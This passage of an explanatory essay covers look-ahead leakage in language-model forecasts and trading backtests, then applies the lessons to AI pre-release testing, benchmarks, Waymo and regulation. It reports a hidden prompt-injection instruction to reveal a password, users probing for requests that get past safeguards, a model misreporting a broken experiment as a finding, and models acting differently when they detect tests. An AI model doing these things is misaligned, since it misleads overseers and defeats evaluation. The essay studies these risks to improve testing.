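They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether economic growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time before this artificial cut-off and 98.0% after it, but only 40% after its real cut-off. The 40% is weak evidence, since it probably means two correct answers in five quarters. A forecaster who is normally right 70% of the time would get two or fewer right out of five about one time in six. The 98% is stronger evidence, because no economist forecasts growth so well.

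Models can also recall the movements of individual shares. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gives the example of Kodak, whose shares soared on 29 July 2020 after news of a government loan. Given only the company's name and the date, a model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to the answer "up". A discussant's slides on the paper report that the model's forecasts predicted returns better where such recall was more likely. An increase of one standard deviation in the recall measure strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about 32%. The measure had no significant effect after the training cut-off.

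In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a test that doesn't require the correct answer. They gave a model the true US interest rate, growth and inflation for a past date and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They told it to use no other knowledge from the three years before that date or from any time after it. They then changed the date to February 2030 and kept the figures the same. A model that follows the instruction should produce the same range of forecasts for both dates. Three leading models from 2025 failed the test, which covered 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. The differences between the two sets of forecasts were especially large around the 2007 to 2009 crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

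For November 2008, the prompt gave an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. The models usually took these figures as the start of a recession when the prompt gave the true date, but put more weight on the risk of inflation when it gave the 2030 date. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, often justified its 2008 forecasts without mentioning any real event, so its explanations would have given readers little reason to suspect a leak.

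Look-ahead leakage explains only part of the difference. The instruction also ruled out knowledge of the bank failures of autumn 2008, which any forecaster would have had that November. Eliseev and Seleznev ran a second version that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. The models failed again, but results from this version don't distinguish knowledge of the future from what was known at the time. Individual answers provide clearer evidence of leakage. In a forecast dated August 2008, the Chinese model Qwen3 relied on the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

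### How leakage changes trading results

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared how five trading agents built on GPT-4o performed on data from before and after the model's training cut-off. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The market rose 13% to 14% in each period, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

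Leakage is a likely cause of the drop, but a change in the market could also have caused it. Sharpe ratios measured over six months are also very imprecise, and the five agents used the same model and traded the same stocks, so they aren't five independent tests. Running strategies without a language model over both periods would have shown how much of the drop had nothing to do with recall.

A better-controlled comparison uses models that differ mainly in the dates of their training text. For the full *DatedGPT* paper, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models, each on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. They used the models to classify 61,290 headlines as good or bad news for a company's shares. A simulated trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the previous year's model classified each year's headlines, and 3.65 when the 2024 model classified all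 of them. Leakage raised the ratio by about 14%, and most of the apparent skill remained without it. A larger model could recall more, so the figure may not apply to GPT-4o.

Leakage can also make results worse. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge the sentiment of headlines with and without the names of companies and their products. They expected the names to help the model recall what happened next. The table gives the average daily return of a simulated strategy, before trading costs, in basis points.

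| Headlines | Names | January 2015 to September 2021, within the training period | October 2021 to December 2022, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Shown | 25.1 | 16.3 |
| Collected from the web | Hidden | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Reuters | Shown | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| Reuters | Hidden | 13.8 | 12.2 |

On headlines from the model's training period, the strategy earned more when company names were hidden. One headline announced that Pfizer would buy the drug company Allergan for $160 billion. With the names shown, GPT-3.5 rated this as bad for Allergan's shares, which rose 6%. The deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%, so the model's rating may have reflected the collapse, which was irrelevant to a one-day trade.

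Numerical models can have a similar problem. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on share returns instead of text, with a separate version for each year. It compared forecasts from versions trained on later data with forecasts from the last version that could have existed on the forecast date. The later versions had larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market. Chen and colleagues suggest that relationships learned from later periods may suit earlier markets less well. The results were more mixed when the training data included shares from around the world.

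A backtest with leakage is therefore unreliable, but it isn't always too favourable. This affects how to read *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which retested two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, that had looked good over six months on five or six stocks. The new tests covered 2004 to 2024 and included companies that had since left the stock exchange. Across 91 randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The next table groups the results by type of year.

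| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20% | Sharpe ratio, years when it lost at least 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The column for falling years is based on very little data. Only 2008 clearly meets the definition, since the index lost just under 20% in 2022. The index ended 2020 higher than it began, so the crash that March counts as part of an ordinary year.

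The agents did badly in 2008 even though their models had probably learned from text about the crisis. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that leakage could only have helped the agents, so they would have done at least as badly without it. That is plausible, but the Allergan example shows that recall can also lead to bad trades. The retest is good evidence that the earlier results were fragile, but weaker evidence of how such agents would trade in a crisis they had not read about.

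### Hiding names and altering facts

If instructions don't work, a researcher can try to remove the clues that prompt recall. Glasserman and Lin's results give mixed support for hiding names. For the Reuters headlines, returns with hidden names were almost as high after the training period as within it, so the backtest with hidden names was a good guide to later returns. For the headlines from the web, returns with hidden names fell by nearly two thirds after the training period. Both comparisons are imprecise because the later period lasted only 15 months.

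Models can often infer details that a researcher has removed from a text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also recognised a 2018 call by the furniture company Ethan Allen from little more than remarks about production delays and design centres. A crisis is even harder to disguise, because removing the virus, the lockdowns and the closed airports from a March 2020 news report would leave the model almost nothing to analyse.

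Another approach is to change the facts and see whether the model changes its answer. *Profit Mirage* removed or rewrote events and replaced price histories with averages or random series. The agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions. Not all of this is recall, because an agent with only a few possible answers would repeat some of them by chance. Running the same test on dates after the training cut-off would provide a baseline.

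A researcher can show that an agent ignores its inputs by altering the facts it is given, but can't show that it trades well this way. If the researcher rewrites March 2020 so that the virus never spreads, nobody knows how shares would have moved, so there is no true outcome to score the agent's trades against.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) tries to correct the model's answer. It uses a special instruction to bring out what the model recalls, then subtracts the effect from the scores the model gives to possible next words. This avoids retraining, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues' objection to memory tests applies here too. A test can prove that a model recalls something but not that it doesn't, because a different prompt might have brought the memory out.

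### Models that stop at a date

Date-limited models, such as the DatedGPT series, are trained only on text from before a set date. A model trained on text up to the end of 2019 has no information about the pandemic, so researchers can fairly test it on March 2020. The series can't provide the same test for 2008, because its earliest model was trained on text up to 2013.

The main weakness is that a researcher tests a different model from the one a fund would use. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes date-limited models with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They came close to strong ordinary models with public weights but still trailed them on some reasoning tasks. Good results from a small model on 2020 data would not show that a much larger one could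 do the same without remembering what happened.

### Testing after the cut-off

Testing a model only on events after its training cut-off requires no special model, but the cut-off can be uncertain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in November 2023, a month after its official cut-off. The model then gave the correct date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues consider the model's release date a safer limit.

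Search tools can leak information about later events, even when results are limited to older pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute was prominent. The pages may have been old, but the search engine seems to have ranked them by what people cared about later. The choice of questions can also leak answers. A researcher in 2025 can score the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" only if the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

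Agents that write their own backtests can also make mistakes that predate language models. *Agentic Trading* (2026) mentions the use of centred moving averages, which combine prices from before and after each date. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) uses programs to check the data and backtest that each agent builds, and fails any run that uses information before it would have been available.

A live trial avoids these problems because researchers record the model's decisions before anyone knows the outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies this to economic indicators, using estimates made before the official figures come out. In trading, a trial with simulated money still assumes the agent could have bought and sold at the recorded prices. Trading real money removes that assumption, but only for the amounts traded. A trial with a small account can't show what would happen if many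 funds used the same model and sold the same shares at the same time, as the quantitative funds did in August 2007.

Live trials are also slow, because it can take years to show that even a good strategy's returns are not luck. By then, a fund would probably have moved to a newer model. GPT-4o can now be tested on about three years of market history that it could not have read about in training, including the tariff shock of April 2025 and the bond market moves of March 2026, but a model released in November 2026 has only a few weeks.

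A test limited to the months after a model's training data ends will seldom include a crisis. If a shock like 2008 or 2020 comes about once in ten years, a six-month trial has roughly a 5% chance of including one. Researchers can wait for the next crash, test an older model on the shocks since its release, or train a small model only on text from before 2020 and test it on that year. With any of these options, a fund would still have to decide whether to use the newest model without knowing how it would trade in a crash.

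## What the record implies for testing AI systems before release

A developer about to release an AI system has the same problem as a fund that can't know how a new trading model would behave in a crash. Before release, developers and sometimes outside testers test the system's abilities, reliability and safety in pre-deployment evaluations. An evaluation resembles a backtest because it runs the system on a sample of past or invented cases, and conditions after release may differ from those cases.

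| | Credit, risk or trading model | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Past loans or market days | Benchmark tasks, invented requests or simulated users |
| Result | A default, or a profit or loss | A grade from a program, a person or another AI model |
| Change in the mix of cases | New kinds of borrowers apply | New users bring new tasks |
| Change in what a case leads to | Borrowers with the same score default more often | The system gets new tools or permissions, so the same mistake does more damage |
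| Reaction to the system | Brokers raise applicants' scores, and rival funds copy a strategy | Users search for requests that get past its safeguards |

Suppose a shop tests an AI assistant that only answers questions, then lets it issue refunds. An error that used to mislead one customer now costs the shop money, and customers have a reason to look for wordings that produce it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models, may leave out the tools, users, permissions and incentives that matter in real use. It also distinguishes ability from propensity. A test can show that a system can do something harmful without showing how often it would.

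### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. A system with a higher failure rate would have a perfect record less than 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

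| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Test cases are often variations on a few scenarios, so they may not be independent. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 30 times, and the system always passes or fails all 30 versions together, the 3,000 trials amount to only 100 independent ones. If the system passes them all, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is then about 3%. A sample of a million loans from the same year had a similar weakness, because the loans were exposed to the same economic conditions.

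The limit also holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose one test task in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction from an attacker, such as text on a web page telling the system to reveal a password. The system follows half of these instructions and otherwise never fails. Its failure rate on the test is 0.05%, so it has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If attackers plant such instructions in 10% of tasks after release, its failure rate rises to 5%, or 50 times the limit.

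The system in this example reacts to each kind of task exactly as it did in the test. Only the mix of tasks has changed, as when a lender expands into riskier score bands. The developer could have found the fault by running a few dozen tasks with hidden instructions and reporting those results separately. A customer who expected many attacks could then have worked out its own failure rate.

An average failure rate is less useful when someone is looking for failures. If one request in 100,000 gets past a safeguard, a program that tries 300,000 independent variations has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

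### Test scores and performance in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Software benchmarks provide some of the clearest evidence, because researchers have checked them closely.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 public software projects. The AI system receives a project's code and a description of a fault, changes the code, and passes if the changed code satisfies tests that the system can't see. For about 18 months, developers reported their scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI then announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting these scores.

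OpenAI audited 138 problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that one of its older models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, mentions an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

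Unlike these faults, which made models look worse than they were, leakage made them look better. OpenAI examined models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required and the software's release notes described. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but nobody could tell how much of the increase came from better programming.

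OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Human reviewers had found that 34% of its tasks were broken. For 9% of the tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass. If the other broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than about 75%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing or remembering requirements missing from the task descriptions.

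Code that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each one. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test score, and they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

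METR, which evaluates AI systems, had already adjusted these figures for inconsistency among the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so the gap doesn't show that the models couldn't meet the standard. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

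A benchmark can also rank models wrongly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave several models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

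*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from an earlier round, when the previous GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and the model presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report could have passed this work.

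The 17-point gap is imprecise because the tasks come from one organisation and cover only a few kinds of work. The averages also understate how much of Epoch's work the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because one model could usually do it well enough, and Epoch has since partly automated that job.

### Waymo's crash record and its freeway suspension

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has one of the longest safety records of any AI system. According to the company's figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often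 than human drivers*, 2026).

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another car had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city it serves.

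The crash figures and the regulator's decision are consistent. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, so the crash rate doesn't include them. Even crashes at closures would barely have changed the rate. If one mile in 1,000 passes a construction closure, and the cars crash ten times as often there as elsewhere, the overall crash rate rises by less than 1%.

Waymo had also paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents. It made corrections and began gradually restarting the service in late July, but its cars kept entering closures. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, cautioned that Waymo's software and vehicles are constantly changing, which makes the company's record harder to interpret. Earlier versions of the system drove many of the 270 million miles.

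### Forecasts checked against real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes closer to a financial backtest than most AI research, because it compares predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates observed after release. The researchers took a sample of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. They tested the method on past data for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they made the forecast before they saw the outcome, so look-ahead leakage could not have improved it.

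The table shows how often the simulation came closer to the actual rate of misbehavior than two simpler forecasts did. One forecast assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous model had in real use, and the other used a test of deliberately difficult prompts.

| Change in the actual rate after release | Simulation beat the previous model's rate | Simulation beat the difficult prompts |
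|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5-fold | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| 1.5-fold or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |

The previous model's rate was usually the better forecast when the rate changed little, which is partly true by definition, since a forecast of no change can't be far wrong in those cases. The simulation did better when the rate changed substantially, but even if the two methods were equally good, it would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time. A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and the simulation won only 11 of all 20 comparisons with the previous rate.

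The result is still useful because developers most need a forecast when behaviour is about to change. The study also found that the simulation was better at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

To measure how much of the error came from using old conversations, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2 and others that users had started with GPT-5.4, then compared the results. Gerardi and colleagues had similarly separated two kinds of error by giving their default models the actual path of house prices. In both cases, researchers could make the comparison only afterwards.

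Conversations with an old model can't include tasks that people attempt only because the new model can do them. An ordinary sample also contains few examples of rare failures, so a developer would learn little from 3,000 replies about a failure that happens once in a million.

### The financial checks applied to AI

Testing on later data is well supported in both finance and AI. For AI, this means using tasks written after a model's training data end, or tasks the developer has kept private. The SWE-bench audits show what can happen without such tasks. But new tasks can still be too similar to the old ones, as the loans used to test the subprime default model were.

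A simple comparison model takes little effort to build, and evidence supports using one. A basic GARCH model produced better VaR estimates than large banks' own models did, and the previous AI model's rate of misbehaviour was hard to beat as a forecast of the next model's rate when little had changed. A developer with an elaborate safety forecast should at least report whether its method has predicted the behaviour of past releases better than the assumption that nothing would change.

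The case for scenarios chosen for their severity rests more on analogy. Bank B estimated the losses from a housing crash accurately but gave the scenario little weight, while OFHEO used a scenario that was too mild. An AI developer could run a version of the reverse stress test, starting from an outcome such as an AI agent deleting a company's customer records. The developer would then work out which permissions and mistakes could lead to that outcome and test those combinations. This can reveal a dangerous fault but not how often it will occur. In the OpenAI study, the simulation predicted actual rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine comparisons.

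Developers can also decide in advance what results would make them withdraw a system. Suppose a developer expects a failure rate of 0.1% and decides to withdraw the system if reviewers find at least 20 failures in the first 10,000 conversations. If conversations are independent, a system with the expected failure rate would reach 20 failures about 0.3% of the time, and one with three times that rate would do so about 98% of the time. The 1996 VaR rule separated good models from bad ones much less reliably, because it used only 250 days of data.

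The calculation assumes that reviewers can recognise a failure. If an automatic checker wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, it will produce about 100 false alarms alongside the ten real failures the developer expected, so people will have to read the flagged conversations. The reason to fix the number early comes from finance, where regulators decided which exceptions to excuse after the crash of March 2020 had happened. A developer that earns money from a system may find it even harder to judge its failures impartially once customers depend on it.

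In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a small group first and expands access if it works well. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank combines simulations with live tests for its customer service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations caught faults such as failed calls to the bank's software tools. The bank still decides what to release based on results with real customers.

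An agent that passes a hundred simulations could still have a failure rate of 3%, so the simulations are better for finding obvious faults than for proving that the agent is safe. Nubank's experience shows that such a process is practical, but not how many serious failures it prevents. Early users may also differ from later ones, and a small trial gives attackers less reason to look for weaknesses.

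Monitoring helps only if someone can act on what it finds, as Goldman's finance chief could and UBS's auditors could not. The Waymo case is direct evidence of this in AI, because California's regulator had the power to remove the cars from freeways before anyone was hurt. Developers who release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give up the option of withdrawing a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall these models, so tests before their release matter more.

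The case for checking how many users depend on one model rests almost entirely on analogy with the crowded trades of August 2007. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. On average, one hospital a year will be affected. If the faults are independent, there is practically no chance that all 100 hospitals will have one in the same year, but if they all use the same model, there is a 1% chance that they will all be affected at once, perhaps with nowhere to send their patients. A test of the model gives the same result in both cases.

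A large AI company at least knows how many customers it has, whereas the quantitative funds couldn't see one another's positions. But the more customers rely on a model, the more damage the company does by withdrawing it. A developer can reduce this damage by keeping the previous version ready for use, as long as that version doesn't have the same fault.

### How far the analogy holds

A bank knows every evening whether its loss exceeded its VaR, but AI developers often have no result that clear. When maintainers in METR's study reviewed code that their projects had already accepted, they rejected almost a third of it, so even experts may disagree about what counts as a failure. Developers may never learn about some harms, such as those that occur when a user follows bad advice months later.

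AI developers also have much shorter records. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. They find that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a developer monitors a model for six months, the leading models at the end of that period can handle tasks about three times as long as the leading models could at the start. The old model's record may then be of little use for predicting mistakes on longer tasks, which it could not have attempted.

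In some ways, AI systems are easier to test than financial models. A credit model predicts the behaviour of borrowers, who may change when the economy or their lender does. An AI developer can observe the system itself, save an unchanged copy, and run that copy thousands of times. The developer can also add or remove one tool and see what difference this makes. Nobody can rerun the US housing market of 2006 with stricter lenders, which is one reason economists still disagree about how much securitization contributed to the defaults.

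Developers can also simulate conditions that have never occurred. A bank had no data from a pandemic before 2020, but the developer of a hospital's AI system can simulate one, with missing records, overloaded staff and conflicting instructions. An AI developer may learn more about such rare conditions before release than a bank could from decades of data.

Simulations still leave things out. In Nubank's, the agent's calls to the bank's software get invented replies, so the simulations can't reveal a fault in the live software. People also have to think of a condition and take it seriously before they can simulate it, and UBS's stress tests fell short in this respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can pass any number of trials without being safe.

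### What the rules require after release

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but many don't apply yet. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how the systems perform throughout their use and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A provider with reason to think a system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, and suspend its use if it presents a risk.

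*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including judging a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. Until December 2027, the Act does not require a lender's AI credit model to have this kind of monitoring.

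Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to test their models, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by a British research institute.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the guidance that replaced SR 11-7 for banks leaves out generative and agentic AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California also requires permits for driverless cars, which is why it could act against Waymo so quickly. AI companies' own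 safety frameworks fill part of the gap. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most such efforts as voluntary.

Neither the EU law nor the California law sets a failure rate at which a developer must withdraw a model. The 1996 VaR rule could set a similar threshold because every bank counted the same kind of event. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single threshold, but a regulator could require each developer to publish its own limits before release and report every time a model exceeds them. Developers would then find it harder to redefine a failure after it happened, though they could still choose limits too loose to ever be exceeded.
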